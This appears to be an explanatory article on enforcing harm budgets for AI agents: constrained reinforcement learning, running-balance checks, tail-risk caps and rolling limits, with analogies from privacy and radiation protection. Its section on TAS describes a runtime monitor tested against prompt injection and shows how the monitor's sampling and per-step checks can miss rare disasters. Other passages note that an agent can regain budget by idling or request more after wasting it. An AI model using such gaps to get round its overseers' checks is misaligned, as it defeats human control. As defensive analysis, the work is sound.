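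Suppose the agent rechecks its plan after opening its database. In database A, the plan would cause 300 points of harm, above the cap of 200. In database B, it would leave half of the budget unused, although some fast steps would clean more records. An agent that planned afresh with a cap of 200 would change course in both cases, cleaning about 3,000 records in A and 2,143 in B. That averages roughly 2,571, over 400 fewer than under the original plan, which was optimal at the start.

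Chong, Miller and Adaska (2012), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply to Haviv that a form of Bellman's principle holds if the constraint changes with the state. In the two-database example, the cap would become 300 in A and 100 in B, and the original plan would be the best way to continue under either cap. Haviv avoids the problem by putting the constraint on each path the process can take instead of on the average.

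Which remedy is better depends on who suffers the harm. A company that owns both databases might be willing to accept more harm where it gains more records. If the databases belong to different companies, the first is unlikely to accept 300 lost customer-hours when the second might have had only 100.

### Mild episodes can offset bad ones in training

So far the agent has known what each method does. In practice, an agent often has to learn this by trial and error over many episodes, and a common approach is to learn the harm price at the same time. After each episode, the training algorithm raises the price if harm was above the cap and lowers it if harm was below:

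new λ = max{0, λ + η × (harm − d)}

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. Methods that update the policy and the multiplier together are called primal-dual.

Suppose that η is 0.001, the penalty starts at 9.95 records per point of harm, and the agent always uses the best policy for the current penalty. In the first episode, it uses only the fast method and does 800 points of harm. This is 600 above the cap, so the penalty rises to 10.55. The agent then switches to the slow method, which does 100 points of harm per episode. The penalty falls by 0.1 after each slow episode and is back at 9.95 after six. The agent then returns to the fast method, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Harm averages exactly 200 points per episode, which meets the cap, but the agent does 800 points in every seventh episode. A smaller η makes the penalty change less, but the agent still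 switches between the same two policies.

Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring such a record. The first adds up the differences between each policy's expected harm and the cap, whether positive or negative. In the cycle above, one excess of 600 and six shortfalls of 100 add up to zero. The second counts only the excesses, which total 600 points for every seven episodes. For primal-dual methods, Efroni and colleagues could prove only that the first measure stays small, and they warned that it allows "error cancellations". Müller and colleagues point out that an algorithm could be unsafe in every second episode and still have a perfect score by the first measure. They note that a self-driving car doesn't make up for hitting a wall in one episode by driving very cautiously in the next.

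Counting only the excesses still has the problem with averages, because both measures use each policy's expected harm. The 1% chance of deleting the login table would add nothing to either measure.

Müller and colleagues proposed an algorithm that damps the cycle, so the agent stops jumping between extremes. It adds a bonus for policies that keep some randomness in their choices and continually pulls the penalty weight slightly towards zero. They tested it on small, randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout the test, and changing its learning rate affected only the speed of the swings. The new algorithm's swings died down, and it settled on a safe policy that was close to optimal.

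They also proved that the total of the excesses over K episodes grows no faster than about K^0.93. The average excess per episode therefore approaches zero, but its bound falls so slowly that halving it takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. Algorithms that solve the linear programme directly have a total bound that grows with the square root of K, so halving the average bound takes only four times as many. The new algorithm did much better in the simulations than its bound suggests, though with settings chosen by experiment rather than those in the proof.

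No learning algorithm can avoid every violation without further information. Müller and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know which actions are harmful has to try an action at least once to find out. This matters less if the agent tries actions on a copy of the customer database.

### How closely do trained agents keep to the cap?

Experiments in this field mostly use simulated robots and vehicles, so they are indirect evidence about agents that work with software. Two influential early contributions were Constrained Policy Optimization, a training algorithm that Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, and Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019. In Safety Gym, a robot might earn reward for reaching a goal and incur a cost whenever it enters a hazardous area. Most methods from this period train an agent for a single cap. Yao, Liu and colleagues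 criticised this practice in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) because a car may need different limits on an empty motorway and in a crowded city.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents keep to a cap after training. The researchers compared ten methods on 34 tasks: 17 from Safety Gym, eight from the similar Bullet Safety Gym, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Every agent learned only from a fixed collection of recorded runs. The researchers tested each method under three caps per task, such as 20, 40 and 80 cost points in Safety Gym, and divided the agent's total cost by the cap, so a result of 1 means the total exactly equalled the cap.

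Their own method, RCDT, trains a model to predict the next action from the recent history, the reward it should still earn and the cost it may still incur. After each step, the software subtracts the cost just incurred from the second target, much as it would update a remaining budget. During training, the method also penalises cost at a price that rises and falls as in the formula above. Results for five of the ten methods were:

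| Method | Safety Gym | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks over the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating all recorded runs | 3.40 | 3.36 | 2.06 | 27 of 34 |
| BCQ-Lag (learns a harm price) | 3.59 | 3.11 | 2.05 | 26 of 34 |
| CDT (reward and cost targets only) | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 11 of 34 |
| TraC (imitates good runs, avoids bad ones) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 4 of 34 |
| RCDT | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 5 of 34 |

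Learning a penalty weight for harm was clearly not enough to keep BCQ-Lag under the cap. Its average harm was two to three and a half times the cap, about as far over as plain imitation. RCDT and TraC did far better, and RCDT earned more reward than TraC in all three sets of tasks. Some figures for older methods come from earlier publications, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

The averages also hide costs above the cap, just as mild training episodes do. RCDT's average cost in Safety Gym was below the cap, at 0.95 times its value, but on four of the 17 tasks the cost was between 1.62 and 2.46 times the cap. Much lower costs on other tasks, such as 0.01 for a simulated walking robot, brought the average down. Each task's figure is also an average over three caps and, for RCDT, five training runs, so some individual results were probably worse.

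A very low ratio of harm to the cap isn't necessarily a success either. By complementary slackness, an optimal agent uses its whole harm budget whenever the cap limits its reward. If an agent uses only 1% of the budget, the cap may make no difference to its task, or the agent may be giving up reward for no reason. In MetaDrive, another Lagrangian method, BEAR-Lag, averaged only 0.39 times the cap, but mainly because it did so little. Its normalised reward was 0.02, compared with 0.69 for RCDT.

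Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens during training. They taught a simulated humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to fly between moving obstacles, with five training runs for each task. The squatting robot, for example, had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground. At each update, their method estimates which policy changes would keep the policy within the constraint, or bring it back if it is outside, and picks the one closest to the change that would most improve reward.

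In the squatting task, the method was safer than both Constrained Policy Optimization and a version of the PPO algorithm that learns how heavily to penalise harm. It earned more reward than Constrained Policy Optimization and about as much as the PPO version. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as the new method, but only when the penalty was the right size, which depended heavily on the task. On the drone task, the share of episodes with a violation stayed low throughout training. The trained policies also worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training.

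The method comes with a proof that, with high probability, violations stay small throughout training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't meet all of the proof's conditions. For example, they ran fewer trial episodes before each update than the proof requires, a minimum that grows with the number of adjustable parameters in the policy. The robots were still safer than the proof guarantees.

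They also used a discount factor below one because it worked better, and they calculated how much this weakens the guarantee. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 would raise the guaranteed limit on the chance of any violation in one of the humanoid's 500-step episodes from the intended 1% to about 30%.

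## How can an episode budget be enforced one action at a time?

A cap on expected harm applies to an average over many episodes, but the software that supervises an agent has to judge one proposed action at a time within a single episode. Suppose the company wants the record-cleaning agent to stay within 200 harm points every time it does the job. The software must decide whether to allow each action without information about what will happen later in the episode. It can do this by keeping a running balance, as a shop does with a gift card.

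### From a total to a check on each step

Let ξ be the most harm that any single episode may do, and number the steps from 0 to n. With a discount factor γ, the cap is

c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γⁿcₙ ≤ ξ

The remaining budget η starts at ξ, and the software updates it after every step:

η₀ = ξ and ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − cₜ)/γ

The formula divides by γ because discounting makes later harm count for less, so the same remaining budget covers more of it. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the update is plain subtraction.

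Wachi and colleagues prove that the whole episode stays within the cap exactly when every step satisfies

cₜ ≤ ηₜ

provided that harm costs are never negative. To see why, apply the update repeatedly from the start, which gives

γᵗ⁺¹ηₜ₊₁ = ξ − (c₀ + γc₁ + … + γᵗcₜ)

The right-hand side is the cap minus the total harm through step t, so ηₜ₊₁ ≥ 0 exactly when that total is within the cap. By the update rule, ηₜ₊₁ ≥ 0 also holds exactly when cₜ ≤ ηₜ.

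Suppose every step passes the check. Then the last one does, so ηₙ₊₁ is at least zero and the total harm is within ξ. Now suppose instead that the total is within ξ. Since no cost is negative, the harm up to any earlier step can't exceed the final total, so it was within ξ as well, and every step passed. (The sum printed in the lemma leaves out the current step, but the proof includes it. Without it, the agent's final action would escape the cap.)

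Only the second half of the argument requires each action's harm to be non-negative. If repairs counted as negative harm, an agent could do 250 points of harm, repair 60 and finish at 190. That total would be within the cap of 200, but the check would have stopped the agent before it reached 250.

An episode budget is therefore a per-action threshold that falls as harm accumulates. In the record-cleaning example, it starts at 200 points and falls by 0.8 after each fast step and 0.1 after each slow one. Splitting a script into smaller calls no longer gets around the limit. The company can also keep its fixed threshold of 1 point to guard against a single disastrous action, and require each step to cause less than 1 point of harm and no more than ηₜ.

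A running balance can divide an episode budget among steps because each step's limit depends on what the agent has already done. *FISAR* (Sun, Kim and How, 2020) called dividing a budget among steps infeasible when an agent is allowed a certain amount of harm over an episode, as in a video game where the player survives a set number of hits. That is true of shares fixed in advance. An even share of 0.2 points per step, for example, would forbid the fast method entirely.

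For a cap on expected harm, the same algebra requires that each step's expected harm not exceed the expected remaining budget. Software that monitors a single run can't check this, because both quantities are averages over all possible runs.

Discounting is also a problem here because the balance grows while the agent idles. With γ = 0.99 and a discounted cap of 20 points, the balance reaches about 54.6 points after 100 idle steps, and the agent may then do all of that harm at once. The rest of this section therefore uses γ = 1.

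### Checking the balance is not planning

Suppose the agent always picks the fastest method that the check permits. It uses the fast method for 250 steps, which brings the balance to zero, and then has to idle for the remaining 750. It cleans 2,250 records. The planner from the previous section also stays within the cap, but it cleans 2,994 records by using the fast method 142 times and the slow one 858 times. Compared with an agent that uses only the slow method, the first agent does 100 more points of harm and cleans only 250 more records.

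The mistake is easier to see near the end of the job, with ten steps and 1 point left. The check permits a fast step, which uses 0.8 points. That leaves 0.2 points, enough for two slow steps, so the agent cleans 9 + 4 = 13 records before it runs out. Ten slow steps would use exactly 1 point and clean 20. If only one step were left with the same balance, the fast method would be better, so the best action depends on the number of steps left as well as the balance.

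In this example, a small change to the check is enough. The software can permit a fast step only if the budget left afterwards would still cover the slow method at every later step. The agent then takes 142 fast steps, fails the check on the 143rd, and finishes with 858 slow ones, which matches the planner's result. A cruder rule, switching to the slow method when 100 points remain, gives 125 fast steps and 875 slow ones, for 2,875 records and 187.5 points of harm.

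Real jobs rarely have such a simple rule, but they have a general one. Let V(k, η) be the largest number of records that the agent can clean with k steps and η points left. Then

V(k, η) = max { r + V(k − 1, η − c) }

where the agent chooses among the actions whose harm c is at most η, and r is the number of records that the action cleans. This is Bellman's principle, which Haviv showed can fail when the cap applies to an average. It holds here because the balance is part of the state.

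### Giving the agent its balance

An agent can learn such plans by trial and error if it can observe its remaining budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) applied this idea in *Sauté RL* ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). They changed the agent's environment without changing the learning algorithm. The agent observes its remaining budget along with everything else, and it receives a large penalty in place of its usual reward at every step where that budget is negative.

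If the penalty is infinite and some policy avoids it, the best policy in the altered environment also solves the original problem. It earns as much reward as possible while staying within the budget with probability 1, or "almost surely". Learning algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so in practice the penalty is a large finite number and the guarantee becomes approximate. For example, if the penalty for exceeding the budget equaled the reward for cleaning 1,000 records, a 1% chance of exceeding it would lower the expected reward by 10 records' worth, and the agent would take that chance to clean 20 more.

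The 2022 experiments used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and two robots from Safety Gym. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright, three standard algorithms learned policies that stayed within the budget in every test run. Constrained Policy Optimization and methods that learn how heavily to penalize harm exceeded it in some runs. On a double pendulum, the methods that cap average harm learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and to act cautiously from others. Average harm stayed within the cap, but harm varied widely between runs, as in the plan for databases A and B.

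In Safety Gym, a few runs of the new method still exceeded the budget, and a few others earned unusually little reward. The average-cap methods earned more reward on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

Sootla and colleagues also hid the balance from the agent while keeping the penalty. On the double pendulum, the agent left much of its budget unused and did the task worse, apparently because it couldn't observe how much of the budget remained. On the single pendulum, hiding the balance made little difference. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the balance at any moment was much the same from run to run.

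The budget is the starting balance, so one trained agent can work under several budgets. Agents trained with random starting balances between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a balance of 60. A company with jobs of different sizes would therefore not need to retrain the agent for each one.

Sauté RL doesn't prevent an agent from exceeding its budget during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) studies state augmentation for safe exploration, which concerns the harm an agent does while still learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies it to tasks with no end.

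Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) also applied the balance to language models in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a step and gave each response a harm budget of 10, with a second model scoring the harm. They considered adding the balance to two existing methods that choose one token at a time, and found that it didn't help. While the balance was positive, it didn't affect which token was chosen, and once it was negative, no later token could bring it back above zero.

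The paper's own method looks further ahead. It samples several possible continuations, uses a small trained network to predict whether each will end within the budget and how helpful it will be, then keeps the most promising. With Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget. With Beaver-7B, which had safety training, all of them did. The "almost surely" in the paper's title describes an optimal policy in theory, not these measured results.

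### What should the agent do when the budget runs out?

The record-cleaning agent can always idle without doing harm, so an empty budget only ends its work. Other jobs may have no harmless action. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) describe an agent with an allowance of 0.1 in a state where every action would use 0.5, so no action can satisfy the constraint.

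Their method, MASE, is designed to stop the agent before it reaches such a state. It estimates the harm of each action, adds a margin for error, and permits the action only if the total fits the allowance. If no action fits, the agent makes an emergency stop before breaking the constraint and starts again from the beginning. Training then penalises the action that left the agent with no permitted options, more heavily when the harm estimates are more certain. In tests on grid-worlds and Safety Gym, the agent broke no constraints, even during training.

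The guarantee depends on an emergency stop that is always available and returns the agent to its starting point. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that this return can be expensive when a person has to intervene, and suggest that the agent could instead learn to return on its own.

Stopping can also cause harm. Suppose the record-cleaning agent has to suspend 50 accounts while it moves them to a new table, and its budget runs out before it restores them. If an administrator notices after eight hours, customers will have lost 400 hours of access, twice the budget. Software that stops counting when the agent stops would record none of those hours.

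To avoid this, the software can check that the agent will be able to afford the way out. For each state s, let m(s) be the least harm the agent must do to get from s to a point where it can safely stop. An action that leads to state sₜ₊₁ is then permissible if

cₜ + m(sₜ₊₁) ≤ ηₜ

If the starting budget is at least m(s₀), the agent always has at least one permitted action, because the first step along the least harmful way out satisfies the rule. If suspending the accounts causes 5 points of harm and restoring them causes another 5, the software blocks the suspension when fewer than 10 points remain. The calculation assumes the software can predict harm and the next state. If it can't, m has to be calculated for the worst case, and the agent will turn back earlier.

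The agent could also ask a person for more budget, but the request will look better than it should if the agent has used its budget badly. After the hasty agent has used its 200 points in 250 steps, another 75 points would allow 750 slow steps and 1,500 more records. That is 20 records per point, twice what an extra point would add at 200 points under the best plan. The gain is this large only because the agent has no points left for the slow method. If the company routinely approves such requests, its real budget for the job is 275 points.

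### Every episode, or the worst few

A cap on every episode rules out any policy with any chance of exceeding it. An average cap of 200 points allows the slow-method agent that has a 1% chance of deleting the login table, even though a deletion brings an episode's harm to 10,100 points. A cap of 200 on every episode would forbid this agent's policy even if the chance of deletion were one in a billion.

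If every useful action carries some small chance of disaster, the agent can only stay idle. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is too restrictive for some applications, and Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that such strict constraints usually reduce reward.

A cap on tail risk is a compromise. It limits the average harm in the worst few per cent of episodes, a quantity known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. In the example, the worst 5% of episodes are the 1% in which the agent deletes the table and another 4% in which it does the usual 100 points. Their mean is

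(1 × 10,100 + 4 × 100)/5 = 2,100 points

of which the deletion accounts for 2,000 and ordinary slow work for 100. A general formula for the harm X of an episode is

CVaR(X) = min { ν + E[max(0, X − ν)]/(1 − α) }

where α is 0.95 for the worst 5% and the minimum is over all values of ν. Here the minimum is at ν = 100, and the formula gives 100 + (0.01 × 10,000)/0.05, which is again 2,100.

With a limit of 200 points, the three kinds of cap tolerate very different chances of deleting the table:

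| What must stay within 200 points | Highest permitted chance of deletion per episode |
| --- | --- |
| Average over all episodes | 1 in 100 |
| Average over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 in 2,000 |
| Every episode | None |

Sootla and colleagues compared their method with an agent trained under a CVaR cap. That agent failed on the robot-arm task. In Safety Gym it was a fairly good substitute, but a significant number of its runs still went over the budget.

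A limit on tail risk is also harder to enforce during a run. The remaining budget depends only on what has already happened in the current episode, but whether an episode is among the worst 5% also depends on how other episodes could have gone. Wachi and colleagues therefore exclude CVaR constraints from the problems their step-by-step method can handle.

### A budget check for language-model agents

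*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a system for agents that call tools. TAS checks the tail risk of each proposed step against what remains of a running budget.

TAS first scores how much each step should count against the episode budget. Simple rules sort each tool call into one of four risk levels, worth 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points, based on words such as "read" or "delete" in the tool's name and signs of personal data or outside recipients. The rules then multiply the points by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for an irreversible action, and by another 1.8 for an outside recipient. A language model also rates the call, and TAS combines the two scores.

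The main experiments used a budget of 20 points. By the rules alone, a search scores 0.4 points and an ordinary edit 2.6, so an agent could make 50 searches or seven edits. Emailing someone outside the company scores at least 39, so TAS would block it whatever the agent had done before. Some of the protection therefore comes from stopping single dangerous calls, as a fixed threshold would. A thousand-step job would need a much larger budget or a different scale, since even 1,000 searches would use up 400 points.

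A tool call can turn out in different ways, so TAS estimates its risk by sampling. For each proposed action, it has the agent's language model generate 200 possible outputs and works out the cost of each. It then takes a weighted average of the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest costs, and compares the result with the remaining budget:

- If the estimate is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step.
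- If the two are equal, the agent takes the step and then stops.
- If the estimate is higher, TAS rejects the action, returns to the state before it and asks for an alternative. After several failed attempts, three for instance, it gives a fixed safe response and ends the run.

Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the user's request or in the results of a tool call. TAS cut the average attack success rate across four language models from 76.9% to 45.2% for attacks in the user's request, and from 48.6% to 29.7% for attacks in tool results. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, at 61.8% without TAS and 63.6% with it. On AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%. Sampling and scoring made runs take about 2.3 times as much computation.

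It is unclear how often TAS blocks harmless work. The paper gives a false positive rate of 36.7% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this equals the share of ordinary tasks that the agent failed to complete for any reason. An agent with no defence failed to complete 43.3%.

The researchers also removed parts of TAS one at a time. These are the average success rates over the four models for attacks in the user's request:

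| Version | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Full TAS | 45.2% |
| Without modelling how steps depend on each other | 57.2% |
| Without extra weight on the highest costs | 62.5% |
| With one sample instead of 200 | 75.5% |
| With average risk instead of tail risk | 78.9% |
| Without the budget constraint | 85.5% |
| No defence | 76.9% |

Looking at the tail seems to matter a great deal, since using the average instead removed all of the benefit. The result for the weights is puzzling because, with the paper's settings, the largest weight in the tail is only about 5% above the smallest, so removing the weights should barely change the estimate. The version without weights may have differed from full TAS in some other way.

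The budget result shows only that blocking actions helps, because removing the constraint removes every reason to block one. Testing whether the running balance helps would require replacing it with a fixed limit per step, which none of the tested versions does.

The benchmarks also don't measure harm that accumulates gradually. In the attack tests, an agent fails if it does what the attacker wants, which can take just one bad call. A thousand fast steps by the record-cleaning agent would not count as a successful attack.

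TAS also checks only the next step's tail risk, which can be far smaller than the episode's. Suppose the 1% chance of deleting the login table is spread evenly over 1,000 slow steps, or about one in 100,000 per step. The mean of the worst 5% of outcomes for a single step is about 2.1 points. The balance falls only from 200 to 100 as the agent works, so every step passes, yet the worst 5% of whole episodes average about 2,100 points. The 2.1 figure also assumes that the software knows the true probabilities. With 200 samples, the chance that any includes the deletion is about 0.2%, so TAS would almost always estimate the step's tail risk at 0.1 points.

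## What do rolling limits prevent, and what do they let through?

An episode budget suits a job that ends. Suppose new customer entries arrive every day and the company leaves the record-cleaning agent running. A budget of 200 points would cover only 2,000 slow steps, after which the agent could only idle. Under a rolling limit, the agent regains some of its allowance as time passes, so it can keep working indefinitely.

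### Four designs

The simplest design divides the steps into fixed blocks of w steps and gives each block its own budget B:

Σ cₜ ≤ B, where the sum runs over the steps of one block

With w = 100 and B = 20, the software resets its harm count after every block of 100 steps. An agent can use the fast method for the last 25 steps of one block and the first 25 of the next, doing 40 points of harm in 50 steps. No stretch of 100 steps can contain more than 40 points, because it overlaps at most two blocks, each limited to 20.

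A sliding window applies the cap to every stretch of w consecutive steps, wherever it starts:

Σ cₛ ≤ B for every step t, where s runs from t − w + 1 to t

Before each action, the software adds the action's harm to that of the previous 99 steps and checks that the total is at most 20. An agent that always takes the fastest permitted step uses the fast method 25 times, then idles until step 101, when its first fast step drops out of the count. An agent that plans ahead can repeat a pattern of 14 fast and 86 slow steps. Every 100-step window then contains 19.8 points of harm. In 1,000 steps, this agent cleans 2,980 records, 14 fewer than under the episode budget.

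Network engineers often control traffic with a token bucket, which also works for harm. The software keeps a balance that starts at b. It subtracts the harm of each action, then adds r, but never lets the balance rise above b. An action may go ahead only if the balance covers its harm. In any T consecutive steps, the agent can use what was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus what the software adds along the way, so

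total harm in T steps ≤ b + rT

With b = 20 and r = 0.2, the agent can take 33 fast steps in a row, because the bucket refills a little as it empties. It can also do up to 40 points of harm in 100 steps. To guarantee at most 20 points in 100 steps, the company could set b to 10 and r to 0.1, but this halves the long-run rate. Over 1,000 steps, the agent could then take only 14 fast steps and would clean 2,098 records.

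The fourth design keeps a running total L that fades by a constant factor ρ at each step:

Lₜ = ρLₜ₋₁ + cₜ ≤ K

The factor ρ resembles a discount factor, except that it scales down past harm instead of future harm. With ρ = 0.99 and a cap of K = 20, an agent that does 0.2 points of harm at every step has a discounted total that approaches 0.2/0.01 = 20 but never exceeds it, so the cap allows the agent to continue at that rate indefinitely.

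The general bound for a fading total takes one line of algebra. Each step's harm equals the change in the total plus the amount that faded:

cₜ = (Lₜ − Lₜ₋₁) + (1 − ρ)Lₜ₋₁

Over T steps, the total can rise by at most K, and at most (1 − ρ)K of it can fade at each step, so the harm is at most K + (1 − ρ)KT. A token bucket with b = K and r = (1 − ρ)K has the same bound. Here, those values are again b = 20 and r = 0.2.

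The two designs differ in how the agent gets its allowance back. An empty bucket refills at a steady 0.2 points a step and is full after 100 idle steps. A fading total of 20 falls quickly at first and then more slowly, reaching 10 after 69 idle steps and about 7.3 after 100.

| Design | Longest run of fast steps | Most harm in any 100 steps | Most harm in the first 1,000 steps | Most harm in the first 10,000 steps |
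| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed blocks (20 per 100 steps) | 50 | 40 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Sliding window (20 in any 100 steps) | 25 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Token bucket (b = 20, r = 0.2) | 33 | 40 | 220 | 2,020 |
| Fading total (K = 20, ρ = 0.99) | 28 | 40 | 220 | 2,020 |

### A limit on the rate, not on the total

All four designs limit the rate of harm but not its lifetime total. A cap of 20 points in any 100 steps allows up to 200 points in a 1,000-step job, 2,000 in 10,000 steps, and 20,000 in 100,000. A per-action threshold has the same defect because it is in effect a sliding window one step long. An episode budget is a window as long as the job. The window length, w, determines how much of the agent's past harm counts against its next action.

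No setting gives an endless job both a finite harm total and a steady rate of work. Suppose the company allows 100 points for the first 1,000 steps, 50 for the next 1,000, then 25, and so on. The lifetime total stays below 200, but in the second 1,000 steps the agent can take only 500 slow steps, and eventually it hardly works at all. If every useful action does at least some minimum amount of harm, a finite lifetime budget allows only a finite number of them.

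Counting the window in steps rather than hours also lets the agent quickly regain its harm allowance by idling. If an idle step takes one second, the agent can do 20 points of harm, idle for 75 steps, and start again little more than a minute later, while the customers from the first burst are still locked out.

### What has to heal

Each design fits a different way of recovering from harm. Suppose the company counts the customers who are locked out at the moment, and treats each new lockout as one point. The count in the software then matches the real number of lockouts under these conditions:

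- With fixed blocks, the company restores everybody's access at the end of each block, for instance in a nightly repair.
- With a sliding window, each lockout lasts exactly 100 steps.
- With a token bucket, a support team repairs lockouts at a constant rate whenever there are any. At r = 0.2, that is one customer every five steps.
- With a fading total, the company repairs 1% of the outstanding lockouts during each step.

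If recovery does work this way, the limit caps the damage outstanding at any moment, which may be what the company cares about. A support team can perhaps cope with 20 locked-out customers at once, but not with 200. The hours customers spend locked out still add up, though, even after they regain access. And if the harm is a leaked home address, it remains after the leak drops out of the rolling count.

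### Why use one anyway?

The best argument for a rolling limit is that an agent that runs indefinitely needs a limit that doesn't run out. The agent's benefits also keep accumulating. If the company was willing to accept 200 points of harm for 3,000 clean records, it has little reason to object to 2,000 points for nearly 30,000, as long as the harm doesn't pile up on the same people. Total harm then grows without bound only because the amount of work does, while the harm per record stays acceptable. The company also doesn't have to guess the number of steps in advance, as it would to set an episode budget or a safe per-action threshold.

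A rolling limit also stops bursts early. If an agent uses only the fast method, the sliding window blocks it after 25 steps and 20 points of harm. That is a tenth of the harm an episode budget would allow before blocking the agent, so someone can investigate while the harm is still small. The window also blocks a single 150-point action, as a per-action threshold would.

A crash that erases the software's count of harm also does less lasting damage under a rolling limit than under an episode budget. With an episode budget, the erased harm goes uncounted until the job ends. A 100-step window is accurate again after 99 more steps, and by then the error can have let through at most 20 extra points of harm.

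### Publishing statistics for ever

Privacy researchers faced the problem of jobs that never end some years ago. Suppose a traffic service publishes the number of commuters at each location every few minutes. Someone could combine these counts with other information to work out where a particular person went. Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the published figures. It guarantees that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy.

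The ε values of successive publications add up, so researchers treat ε as a budget. But a service that publishes forever would have to spread a finite budget over infinitely many publications. Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues explain in *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (2014) that hiding everything a commuter ever does would take infinite noise. Protecting only single visits is possible, but it leaves the commuter's route exposed.

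Their compromise, w-event privacy, protects any sequence of events that fits within w consecutive time points. They prove that a sliding window is enough to achieve it. If εₖ is the amount spent at time k, the rule is

Σ εₖ ≤ ε for every time i, where k runs from i − w + 1 to i

Once a step falls out of the window, the budget spent on it becomes available again. Kellaris and colleagues also considered fixed blocks and found the boundary problem from the record-cleaning example. A window can straddle two blocks, so each block may spend only ε/2 to keep the window's total within ε. Likewise, a company that uses fixed blocks and wants to guarantee at most 20 points in any 100 steps has to give each block 10.

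They then developed two methods for dividing the budget within a window. Both skip a publication when the last published figures are still close enough. One method spends half of the available publication budget each time it publishes, so it always has some left, and recovers the amount when that publication leaves the window. The other gives every time point an equal share. A publication can also use the unused shares of earlier time points, but then an equal number of later ones must publish nothing. Without that pause, the window would soon move past the skipped time points while still containing the larger publication, and total spending could exceed the budget.

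The equal-share method would allot the record-cleaning agent 0.2 points per step. A fast step needs four shares, so the agent would idle for three steps, take the fast step, and then idle for three more. That permits one fast step in seven, an average of about 0.11 points per step. The rule is safe and easy to follow, but the agent would use little more than half of what the window allows.

The University of Salzburg's *Benchmarking w-event differential privacy mechanisms* calls the approach the current gold standard for data streams. The newer *Infinite Stream Estimation under Personalized w-Event Privacy* (2025) gives each user a separate window length and budget. *Personalized w-Event Privacy for Infinite Stream Estimation* (2026) points out that software needs to store only the recent windows and can update a window's total at each step instead of recalculating it. A company could likewise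 give each customer a separate window and harm budget, with longer windows for those who would take longer to recover.

Losses of privacy, however, don't heal. If somebody reconstructs a route from last month's figures, they still know it this month. The window works because the guarantee covers only short sequences, and Kellaris and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hide several separate sequences from the same person. They contrast it with an earlier idea, decayed privacy, which treats old data as no longer private and so comes much closer to assuming that the loss heals.

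### Radiation doses over a career

Rules for people who work with radiation limit their dose over two time spans. In *Dose limits*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends an average of at most 20 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of dose) a year over defined five-year periods, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. According to the Health Physics Society, the commission chose the higher single-year figure to allow some flexibility.

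The five-year periods are fixed, each with a limit of 100 mSv, so they have the boundary problem. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, or 200 mSv in four years. European law avoids this with a sliding window. The basic safety directive (EU, 2013) sets a normal limit of 20 mSv in any single year. National authorities may authorise up to 50 mSv in a year in special circumstances, provided that the annual average over any five consecutive years is no more than 20 mSv.

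These limits do not assume that the body recovers. ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1990) presumes that even small doses may cause harm such as cancer, with no threshold below which the risk disappears. The yearly limit comes from a lifetime total. Cool's *On what basis are the occupational dose limits set to be higher* explains that the commission judged one sievert over a working life, with a risk of about 5%, to be the most that is acceptable. At 20 mSv a year, a worker reaches one sievert after 50 years.

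The rolling limit on radiation exposure protects workers from permanent harm because their careers end, which limits their lifetime dose. An AI agent has no retirement age, so a company that applied the same rule to an agent that runs indefinitely would have the yearly cap without the lifetime limit that justified it.

An older American guideline explicitly limited the lifetime dose. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reprints a 1975 table that limits accumulated dose to 5 × (N − 18) rem, where N is the worker's age and one rem is 10 mSv. This resembles a token bucket with no cap that gains 5 rem a year from the age of 18. Someone who first works with radiation at 30 has 60 rem available, so the table's separate yearly limits are needed to prevent a very large dose in one year.

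The current American limit on workers' radiation doses is 5 rem a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. In July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses stay below multiyear ones. According to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the commission still uses a linear model of risk and found no adequate evidence that any dose is categorically safe.

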